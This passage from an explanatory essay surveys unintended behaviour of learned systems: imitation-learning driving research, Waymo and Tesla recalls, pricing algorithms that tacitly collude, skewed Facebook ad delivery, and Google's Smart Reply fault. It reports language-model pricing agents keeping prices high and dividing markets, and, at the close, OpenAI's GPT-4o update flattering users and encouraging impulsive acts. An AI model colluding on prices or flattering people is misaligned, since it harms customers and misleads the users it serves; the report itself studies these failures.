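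The researchers counted a failure as this type if the car stood still, without trying to accelerate, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The proportion of such failures rose with the amount of training data. In most conditions, the best results came from 10 hours of demonstrations, not 50 or 100. Codevilla and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the data, because extra hours in the same town mostly added more ordinary driving and waiting.

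To fix this, they made the network estimate the car's speed from the image as well. It then has to extract cues such as open road or a traffic light's colour, which also help to show when the car should move. The table gives the percentage of successful trips.

| Traffic | Familiar town, without remedy | Familiar town, with remedy | New town and weather, without remedy | New town and weather, with remedy |
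|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Moderate | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

This helped greatly on empty streets but little in moderate traffic in the new town, and some cars still failed to restart. A modular system that explicitly detects traffic lights avoids this confusion. But Codevilla and colleagues note that such systems can miss causes that nobody modelled. The modular systems they tested did no better overall.

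Two networks trained on the same driving recordings differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. One was more likely to hit other cars, while the other tended to stop when there was no danger. The recordings didn't determine how cautious a driver should be, so the networks' caution depended on the seed.

### Sixty days of driving

Waymo's Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) tried imitation with much more data in *ChauffeurNet*, training a network on about 30 million examples of real expert driving, or about 60 days at the wheel. They also made the task easier by having other software interpret the sensor data and give the network a simplified map from above, with road users drawn as boxes. The network produced a path, and a controller turned it into steering and acceleration. The researchers had removed recordings in which the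 car stood still for long periods, which probably reduced the problem of cars that stop and don't move off again.

The map also showed the car's positions over the past few seconds, and the researchers recognised that the network could use these as a shortcut. Human drivers slow down before a stop sign, so a network can learn to stop only when the past positions show that the car is already slowing, and it will then never begin to slow by itself. The researchers removed the past positions from half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other information to decide when to stop.

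Plain imitation was still not enough. In 20 simulated encounters with a parked car, the network hit it about half the time and sometimes got stuck behind it. In another 20 trials, the network's car started off-centre and pointing slightly the wrong way as it approached a bend, and it never recovered.

The researchers then created mistakes that the human drivers had not made. In recorded drives, they shifted the car by up to half a metre either way, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the original route. Like DAgger, this supplied examples of how to correct mistakes, but without anyone drifting on a real road. The researchers also added penalties for hitting things and leaving the road.

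Even with both changes, the network hit the parked car about half the time. Some of the artificial paths ran through other cars, so training rewarded the network for copying a collision while also penalising it for colliding. When the researchers switched off the reward for copying in a random half of the examples, collisions with the parked car fell to 10 per cent. This network also recovered from every bad starting position. It sometimes drove too aggressively, grazing the edge of the road when it tried to pass a much slower car. It later drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues say it was not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

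On 10,000 ordinary test examples, the plain imitator predicted the human's path more accurately than the final network did, but it drove far worse, hitting the parked car half the time. Choosing between the two by their accuracy on recordings would therefore have favoured the worse driver.

### Larger models, simulation and reinforcement learning

Driving models have grown a great deal since 2019, but a recent experiment suggests that size and data alone will not fix these faults. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, studied simulated robot arms that learned from scripted movements designed to resemble human ones. In one task, 50,000 demonstrations gave slightly worse results than 10,000 from the same source. Both sets had the same mix of data, so a lack of variety in the added demonstrations can't explain the decline. Networks four times larger, with 540 million parameters,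 showed the same decline.

Networks that chose one action at a time also failed almost completely, even with an endless supply of new demonstrations, while networks that committed to 25 actions at once did well. This may be because errors have fewer chances to build up when a network makes fewer decisions, but Park and Levine cite a study that casts doubt on this explanation and leave the question open. Experiments on robot arms are only indirect evidence about cars, especially as car makers no longer rely on imitation alone.

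Waymo also trains its driver by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which in principle addresses both faults. The policy has to deal with the results of its own errors, and one that waits for a brake light before braking will crash and lose reward. This works only if the simulated traffic reacts to the car, which is why Waymo says replaying recorded traffic is inadequate. Its newer simulator can also create scenes that cars rarely or never meet, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026). Tesla planned more reinforcement learning in its own simulator and a model about ten times larger, according to notes by Dolphin Research.

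Waymo also uses a method similar to DAgger. A program called the Critic searches the fleet's driverless trips for poor driving, and the company generates better alternatives and trains its software on them. These trips now far outnumber its recordings of human drivers, so most of its data come from situations its own software got into.

Reinforcement learning brings back the problem of choosing a reward. The Critic evaluates safety, obedience to traffic law, smoothness and comfort, which are all proxies for good driving. Waymo also builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. If that model is wrong about an unusual object, the simulator may portray the object wrongly and the Critic may not detect that the driver handled it badly. The separate onboard check could still reject a path that leads to a collision, but it is less clearly suited to catching a car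 that stays stopped for no good reason.

The two companies' accounts describe training methods but not how often their cars still drift, copy a misleading cue or fail to restart. Outsiders therefore have to judge largely from incidents and recalls, which rarely show what the software had learned.

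## What have driverless cars done on public roads that their makers did not intend?

Waymo's driverless taxis have passed stopped school buses, driven into flood water and entered closed freeway lanes, and the company has recalled its software over each problem. A software recall seldom requires taking a car in for repair. American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if it has already fixed every car. In May 2025, for example, Waymo recalled 1,212 cars that could run into chains and gates, months after it had updated the software in all of them, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

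These filings are the best public record of what went wrong, because the company has to describe the defect to an agency that can investigate further. They are less useful for finding the cause. Waymo left the space for it on the standard form blank in its filings on school buses, floods and freeway construction zones.

### Behaviour that people programmed

A car can break a traffic law because its maker chose to let it. In early 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because a test version of its Full Self-Driving software could roll without stopping through a junction where every driver has to stop. Tesla had allowed this only if the car was moving at no more than 5.6 miles per hour, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or lower, and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. NHTSA objected, and Tesla switched the function off.

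That was easy because the rolling stop was a setting. A network trained on recordings of human drivers might also learn to roll through stop signs, since many people do, but its engineers would have no such setting to switch off. They would have to change the training or add a rule that overrides the network.

In the summer of 2024, Waymo's cars kept neighbours awake by honking at one another in a San Francisco car park. Waymo had recently programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them. This worked well in the city, but in the car park dozens of Waymos were backing into tight spaces next to one another. The company said it had not expected this and updated the software.

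On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights in a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm what to do, and so many asked at once that some waited a long time for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

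### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, had soon counted 19 such cases since the start of the school year. In one, the Waymo drove past while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

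Waymo explained the fault in a December filing on 3,067 cars, published by NHTSA as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

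This can happen even if nobody changes the rule about priority vehicles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car moves on whenever it estimates a chance above 0.5 that it is blocking a bus. The old prediction method gives 0.3 for a bus that is picking up children, so the car waits. The new method gives 0.6 for the same bus, so the car goes. Engineers who tested the new method on ordinary traffic might have found it more accurate than the old one.

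This fault probably does not explain every case. Waymo says it first appeared in the August release, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, and that the earliest known example was on 22 September. But Atlanta's schools reported six cases going back to May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the earliest of them did happen in May, something else must have caused it.

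Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made them better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. Austin's school officials disagreed and listed at least five violations that happened after the company had told them about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, although some of those cars may not yet have received the final update.

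In a later case, the immediate cause was a remote worker's wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates accidents, describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The findings are preliminary, but changing how the car predicts what a bus will do would not have prevented the worker's mistake.

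### Closed lanes and flooded roads

One evening in April 2024, a Waymo returning to its San Francisco depot pulled over in a coned-off area by a freeway ramp. Five more Waymos and several human drivers followed it in, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The first car could not leave by the ramp because Waymo did not yet allow its cars on freeways without a person at the wheel.

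Waymo began offering driverless freeway trips in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, gives the company's account of 13 incidents that followed. On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of such closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

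Elliot Slade was travelling home with his fiancée that month when their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police chasing it. He told CBS News that he could see signs and lights and thought they were going to die (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The car eventually left the freeway for a residential street.

Waymo says that in these incidents the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard, or done both. Its filing does not establish which applied to any of the seven cars in May. Better detection of cones would help only with the first problem, because a car could detect the cones and still enter the closed lane to avoid, say, braking hard in front of a lorry. Waymo changed both the detection and the priorities, and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

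Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the latest incidents happened after an earlier restriction and after the corrections Waymo made following the May incidents (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo soon stopped using freeways nationwide. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the resulting recall covers 4,488 cars and that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

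In one of the incidents that led to the ban, on 6 November, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic without cones on a freeway south of San Francisco to clear debris. A Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, and officers swerved to block it, as Potter describes in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. A human driver who had never seen officers hold back traffic this way would probably have stayed behind the flashing lights.

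On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. In May Waymo recalled 3,791 cars that might do the same on faster roads. The cars needed to respond better to flood water as well as detect it, and Waymo had no permanent remedy when it filed the recall.

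### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo's other recall in November 2026 followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) gives the sequence from the company's filing:

1. An officer signalled to the Waymo to stop, and it stopped.
2. Crossing traffic briefly hid the officer from the car.
3. The junction looked clear, and the car moved forward.
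4. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

Waymo probably described the same collision in a federal crash report, though the day of the month is blacked out in the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026). Waymo reported that the crash happened in Austin, that its car was moving at 8 miles per hour, and that an officer had directed the other car into the junction. Both cars needed towing, and nobody reported an injury. Waymo wrote that its car stopped and went on once the cross traffic had cleared, but did not mention that an officer had told it to stop, so the report leaves out the behaviour that led to the recall.

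The sequence suggests that the car responded to the officer only while one was in view. But the software may instead have retained the instruction and wrongly treated it as no longer in force. Human drivers usually assume that an order to stop holds until someone waves them on. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving depends on this kind of social understanding as much as on traffic rules, and that this was always going to be the hard part for robotaxis. On 6 November, Waymo completed an update for junctions under manual control.

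### Red lights and wrong-way driving in Teslas

Tesla's Full Self-Driving requires a person to watch the road and take over when necessary, so its mistakes affect other road users only if the driver doesn't correct them in time. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using it. The investigation covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles, according to *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Cars had run red lights and driven against the direction of travel while changing lanes. The agency began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Reuters, 2025).

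In December the agency sent Tesla questions about how well the software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). It later gave the company until 23 February 2026 to answer some of them. The agency's published documents show no finding or recall from the investigation so far.

NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation into crashes in glare and other poor visibility to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can come before a recall, because the software did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired until just before the crashes. In October 2026 the agency also began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three links to videos, and the agency had not yet decided whether to investigate.

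### Which of these behaviours did the cars learn?

Only the makers could answer this fully, and they have published little about it.

| Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops | Programmed |
| Honking in the car park | Programmed |
| Waiting for answers in the power cut | Programmed procedure; what made a car ask is unknown |
| Passing school buses after the August 2025 release | A designed feature combined with a prediction method of unknown origin |
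| Passing a school bus on 12 January 2026 | A person's wrong answer; why the car needed to ask is unknown |
| Driving into flood water | Unknown |
| Entering construction zones and closed lanes | Unknown |
| Moving off when the officer was hidden | Unknown |
| Red lights and wrong-way driving in Teslas | Unknown |

The behaviour in the unexplained cases was not necessarily learned, even though both companies train their driving models end to end. Waymo's cars also use maps and a separate system that checks each path, and a fault in either could send a car into a closed lane. The investigation into Tesla covers the earlier Beta software as well as the present version, so the company's description of its current network would not establish the cause in every case.

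The wording of the filings gives little indication of whether a behaviour was programmed or learned. When Waymo writes that a car gave the wrong priority to a hazard, the priority may be a number that an engineer typed in or the combined effect of millions of trained parameters. The toy chess program would have made the same moves whether its weight for mobility was typed in or learned. A quick repair is no clearer evidence. Waymo decided on its school-bus update on 30 October and began installing it six days later, which is consistent with an added rule but also with a network that the company had already retrained.

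Engineers with access to the system can test the cause directly. They can replay a recorded encounter with a school bus using the old prediction method and then the new one, keeping everything else the same. If the car waits in one replay and drives on in the other, the change in prediction caused the difference. They can then check whether a person wrote the prediction method or a training run produced it. This is harder when a single network does everything, because there may be no separate prediction part to swap.

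Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether the software was driving. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas in June 2026 and killed a woman inside, local authorities said its driver-assistance system had been on. But the NTSB's preliminary investigation found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026).

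### Why a fix may not hold

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school-bus update had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars. The agency said most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

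Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the update helped. The fault had been widespread for only about two months before the repair, and almost a year then passed before the inquiry. Suppose Waymo's cars passed ten stopped school buses a month for two months, and then two and a half a month for twelve. Then 30 of the 50 incidents would have come after the update, even though it had cut the monthly number by three quarters. A fair comparison would need the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus in each period. Even if the update greatly reduced the number of incidents, it left some causes in place, including the kind of mistake the remote worker made in January.

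Repairs also tend to cover only the kind of incident that prompted them. Waymo's response to the Phoenix cases included better information about planned closures, which could not have helped a car when officers had just stopped traffic to clear debris. As with the rings of stones that beat KataGo, each new variation may need its own repair.

Waymo's software had a feature for keeping out of the way of buses before August 2025, and it did not cause this fault until a change to another part of the system made it dangerous. Engineers therefore have to retest old behaviour after each release, including behaviour they did not plan to change. They also have to check repairs for side effects. Waymo's freeway remedy makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so a car that is wrong about this will drive unusually slowly in fast traffic.

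When a company cannot yet correct the driving, it can limit where and when its cars operate. Waymo did this on the day of the flood incident by changing its maps and its rules for bad weather. Such limits work only if the company can predict where the danger will be. CBS News reports that in May Waymo had to pause its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Keeping cars off freeways is more reliable, but the company then gives up the freeway service that the repair was supposed to make safe.

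### Fewer crashes, stranger mistakes

Despite these incidents, Waymo's cars have a good crash record. A peer-reviewed comparison published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

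Waymo's researchers carried out that study, so the company paid for it and chose the method. They had to estimate how many minor crashes people never report to the police. A different estimate would change the result somewhat, but it is unlikely to remove a difference this large, particularly in serious crashes, which the police usually record.

Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injury, whereas human drivers would have been expected to cause 78 and 26. Waymo staff worked on this study too, but the figures for human drivers came from Swiss Re. NPR reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers, though these analyses were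 journalism and were not peer-reviewed.

A driverless car can crash less often than people do and still make mistakes that people rarely make. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, 60 because of speeding, alcohol, tiredness or distraction and 40 because they misjudged a situation. Suppose a computer would avoid all of the first group and 30 of the second, but would have five other crashes because of mistakes such as driving off when an officer disappears from view. It would have 15 crashes, 85 per cent fewer than people, but probably most of the attention would go to the five that people would almost never have.

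Many of the mistakes do not appear in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane incidents. In the school-bus filing, it said its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while illegally passing a bus. That reduces the danger, but a child who runs out from behind a bus may leave any driver too little time to brake. In January 2026 a Waymo that was not passing a bus struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough, given the young pedestrians on the street at drop-off time.

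The incidents are also rare for the amount of driving. Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week. At that rate, the 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days are about one per 260,000 trips. The rate per freeway trip must have been higher, since most trips don't use a freeway, but outsiders can't calculate it unless Waymo publishes the number of freeway trips.

The good record does not cover freeways, because the data in the peer-reviewed study end in January 2025, ten months before Waymo offered driverless freeway trips to the public. These comparisons also exclude Tesla, whose Full Self-Driving software shares the driving with a human. Without knowing how often the human prevented a crash, nobody can tell from Tesla's crash rate how well the software would drive alone.

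Errors by cars with the same software are also more likely to occur together. If one person misreads a row of cones, most of the drivers behind will probably read it correctly, but on 18 May seven Waymos drove between the cones. A fleet with a low average crash rate may therefore still put many cars in the same dangerous place after one bad update or in one unfamiliar situation.

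## What has surprised the makers of pricing, advertising and chat software?

Economists who study pricing software can see the kind of detail that Waymo's filings omit, because they write the programs themselves and run them in simulated markets. In one simulation, two simple programs learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Outsiders have also run experiments on Facebook's advertisements, and Google and OpenAI have published accounts of how their own writing software went wrong.

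### Two programs that stopped undercutting each other

Shops that sell similar goods have a reason to undercut one another, which keeps prices down. They could all earn more by agreeing to keep prices up, but competition law forbids that. They may get the same result without an agreement if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion, and many think it is very hard for people to achieve.

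*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pricing programs could learn to collude by trial and error. In the basic simulation, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm sets the price that earns it the most in a single period, given the other's price, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93. In every period, each firm's program picks one of 15 prices, ranging from just below 1.47 to just above 1.93.

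The programs use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an entry, Q, for every combination of last period's two prices and its own next price, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry estimates how much profit, now and later, the program will make by charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

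new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + 0.95 × best Q in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how fast new results replace old ones. The best Q in the new situation is multiplied by 0.95, so next period's profit counts slightly less than this period's. If α is 0.15, the old Q is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best Q in the new situation is 6, the entry becomes 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6) = 5.15. The rule has no term for the rival's profit or for cooperation.

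At first the programs choose prices at random, and they gradually start using their tables instead. In the case the researchers studied most closely, about two thirds of choices were still random after 100,000 periods. Once prices had settled, the researchers calculated a "profit gain", which is 0 per cent if the firms earn what they would under competition and 100 per cent if they earn as much as a monopolist.

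| Simulation | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, with demand that varies at random | 70–80% |
| Two firms that give little weight to future profit | 16% |
| Two trained programs that meet new rivals, at first | about 20% |

With a gain of 85 per cent, each firm's profit was about 44 per cent above the competitive level. Programs that gave little weight to future profit gained hardly anything, as theory predicts, because rivals retaliate only after a price cut has raised profit.

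A made-up example shows why retaliation matters. Two shops each earn 10 per period when both charge a high price and 6 when both charge a low one, and a shop that cuts its price alone earns 14. If its rival then charges the low price for two periods, the first shop earns 14 + 6 + 6 = 26 over three periods, compared with 30 if it had kept its price high. If the rival never reacts, the first shop can keep its price low and earn 42.

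Calvano and colleagues tested whether their programs retaliated against price cuts. They forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let both carry on. The other program cut its own price in the next period, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54 on average. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut typically lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent, and it was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

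### Did the programs collude or fail to compete?

Prices can also stay high because a program never learns that a lower price would earn more. Suppose one of the two shops' programs tried the low price early on, when its rival's price was also low, and recorded a profit of 6. It now earns 10 at the high price and never tries the low one again, although a cut would earn it 14. The feed that stopped showing gardening posts got stuck in the same way. Retaliation plays no part in keeping the price high here, and a slightly better program would cut its price.

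Several studies suggest that this happens in simulations. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that programs operating batteries quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and showed that poor exploration could be the cause. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, accept that some of this collusion is spurious, since programs sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov ran simulations in which more sophisticated programs exploited those that seemed to collude.

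den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, dispute the test for retaliation itself. They show that prices can fall and recover in the same way when neither program follows a collusive strategy. One detail in the original results fits their doubts. The second program cut its price by about the same amount however large or small the forced cut had been, so it may simply charge a low price in almost any unfamiliar situation. Even so, a rival that reacts like this makes price cuts unprofitable, whether or not we call the reaction a punishment.

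The objection about time is harder to answer. With typical settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods, or about 19 months at one period a minute, before their behaviour settled. Prices started to rise well before then, but in the programs' objective a profit 100 periods away counts for only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, as much as the same profit today. A firm that discounted future profit this heavily would have no reason to wait for collusion to emerge.

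The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both firms have to use the same algorithm, settings and choice of prices, and start at the same moment. That much coordination would probably require an agreement between them, which is already illegal. A simple alternative pricing rule also did better than Q-learning, so either firm would have a reason to switch.

A firm could first train its program in a simulator, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. But when Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell to about 20 per cent, then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Their experiment is good evidence that retaliation can emerge without being programmed, but weak evidence about real shops, especially as nobody has shown that many of them use Q-learning.

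### Petrol stations in Germany

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices, most of which occurred around then. A station might adopt the software because it already expects better margins, so the researchers relied on differences in adoption by the stations' headquarters.

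Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Assad and colleagues reported in a 2020 working paper that, where there were exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent if both did. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, that would be an extra 2.8 cents.

Better demand forecasting alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also have helped stations with no competitors. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, but not that it learned to do so. The researchers could not see the code, and a hand-written rule could have had the same effect. If two stations' software is written to match every price cut at once, neither station has much reason to cut its price.

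### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices. Each model received a written history of the market and instructions to pursue long-run profit, and the models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Their speed weakens the objection about training time. A language model has already been trained on a great deal of writing about business, so it does not have to learn by trial and error that price wars are expensive. The researchers found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices.

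They also found that innocent-looking differences in the instructions' wording could change prices substantially. A shopkeeper could therefore unknowingly choose wording that leads to high prices.

Later experiments have gone beyond two sellers of similar products. In one, described in *Institutional AI* (2026), simulated firms run by language models divided several markets between them, each concentrating on different goods, although they could not communicate. In another, online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of language models that shop for people.

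### What the law covers

American law generally treats high prices as collusion only when there is an agreement between firms. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), the algorithmic pricing cases that have reached US courts involved such an agreement. In one, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to carry out the agreement. A California law in force since January 2026 restricts pricing software that competitors share, but it does not appear to cover two firms whose separate programs reach high prices on their own.

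Legal scholars and economists disagree about what a wider rule should prohibit. The legal economist Joseph Harrington would test for a strategy that rewards high prices and punishes price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* argues that this test would miss some cases, because prices can stay high indefinitely without punishment. Others say that high prices harm customers however the program arrived at them. But a rule based on price alone could catch a firm that has only chosen its own best price.

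Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities could demand a firm's program and test it in a simulated copy of its market, which they could never do with a human manager. The test would also have to include the rivals' programs, because the tendency to collude depended heavily on which programs had learned together.

### Why a job advertisement can reach mostly men

When someone opens Facebook, advertisers compete in an automatic auction to show them an ad. The software uses each advertiser's bid and an estimate of how likely this person is to respond, much as the ranking model predicts reactions to posts. An employer can include everyone in the target audience and still reach mostly men, for either of two reasons.

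The first is price. Suppose an employer bids 2 dollars a click for a job advertisement, and the software predicts that 2 per cent of both men and women would click, so each view is worth 4 cents. If other advertisers bid 3 cents to reach a man and 5 cents to reach a woman, the job advertisement wins only the auctions for men.

Click predictions can also cause fewer women than men to see an advertisement, even when both cost the same to reach. If a click is worth $2 to the advertiser and the software predicts that 3 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women will click, a view is worth 6 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. If everyone else bids 4 cents per view, the advertisement is shown only to men. In practice, bids and predictions vary from person to person, so some women would still see it.

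Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought advertisements on Facebook and gave them the same broad target audience. The advertisements' budget and content both affected who saw them. Advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was about 90 per cent male in the most extreme case, while those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was about 85 per cent female. Housing advertisements also reached audiences that differed in racial makeup.

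The researchers wanted to know whether people's reactions or the software's predictions caused the skew. They made some of the pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still analyse the image. Delivery was still skewed, which is strong evidence that Facebook's software classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested before anyone reacted.

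The budget affects who sees an ad because views are sold by auction. If 1,000 men are available at 3 cents a view and 1,000 women at 5 cents, software that buys the cheapest views first will spend a budget of 30 dollars entirely on men. A budget of 80 dollars would reach everyone.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2019) describe a field test of an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertisement was meant to reach men and women equally, but more men saw it. Women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click, so a lack of interest does not explain the gap. Other advertisers were paying more to reach young women, and the software favoured cheap views, so better predictions of who wants the job would not fix the problem.

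In June 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, settled a US Department of Justice case over housing advertisements and agreed to build a system that makes the people who see a housing advertisement more like those eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They found that it reduced the differences between groups but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget would reach fewer people. They also objected that the settlement lets Meta close a gap by showing an advertisement less to one group without showing it more to the other.

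### "I love you" as an answer to everything

In 2015 Google was developing Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails. One neural network turned an incoming email into a list of numbers, and a second used the list to write likely replies. According to Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), an early prototype suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything. The engineers had agreed not to read the emails it learned from, so they could not look through the data for the reason.

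The makers worked out that the system was producing likely replies, as they had trained it to do. "I love you", "Thanks" and "Sounds good" are all very common in email, so the system suggested them when no other reply was clearly more likely. A work request can have dozens of suitable answers in slightly different words, and each may be less likely than one stock phrase.

The engineers corrected this by comparing how likely a given reply was after a particular email with how common that reply was in general. This example uses invented numbers for an email asking for a report by Friday.

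| Reply | Likelihood after this email | Likelihood after any email | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I love you" | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1 |
| "You'll have it by Friday" | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 20 |

The first reply is three times as likely, but the email did not make it more likely. But the ratio could be very high for a bizarre reply that almost nobody sends, so the system still has to account for how likely each reply is.

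The same objective caused a second fault. When the engineers asked for the three most likely replies, they sometimes got three ways of suggesting a meeting tomorrow. They fixed this with another learned system, which grouped replies by meaning so that the three suggestions would differ. Google caught both faults before the public launch. The software had often suggested "I love you" to Google's own staff at work, and their feedback helped to remove that suggestion, according to Google's product announcement.

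### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI did not catch a much more serious fault before releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

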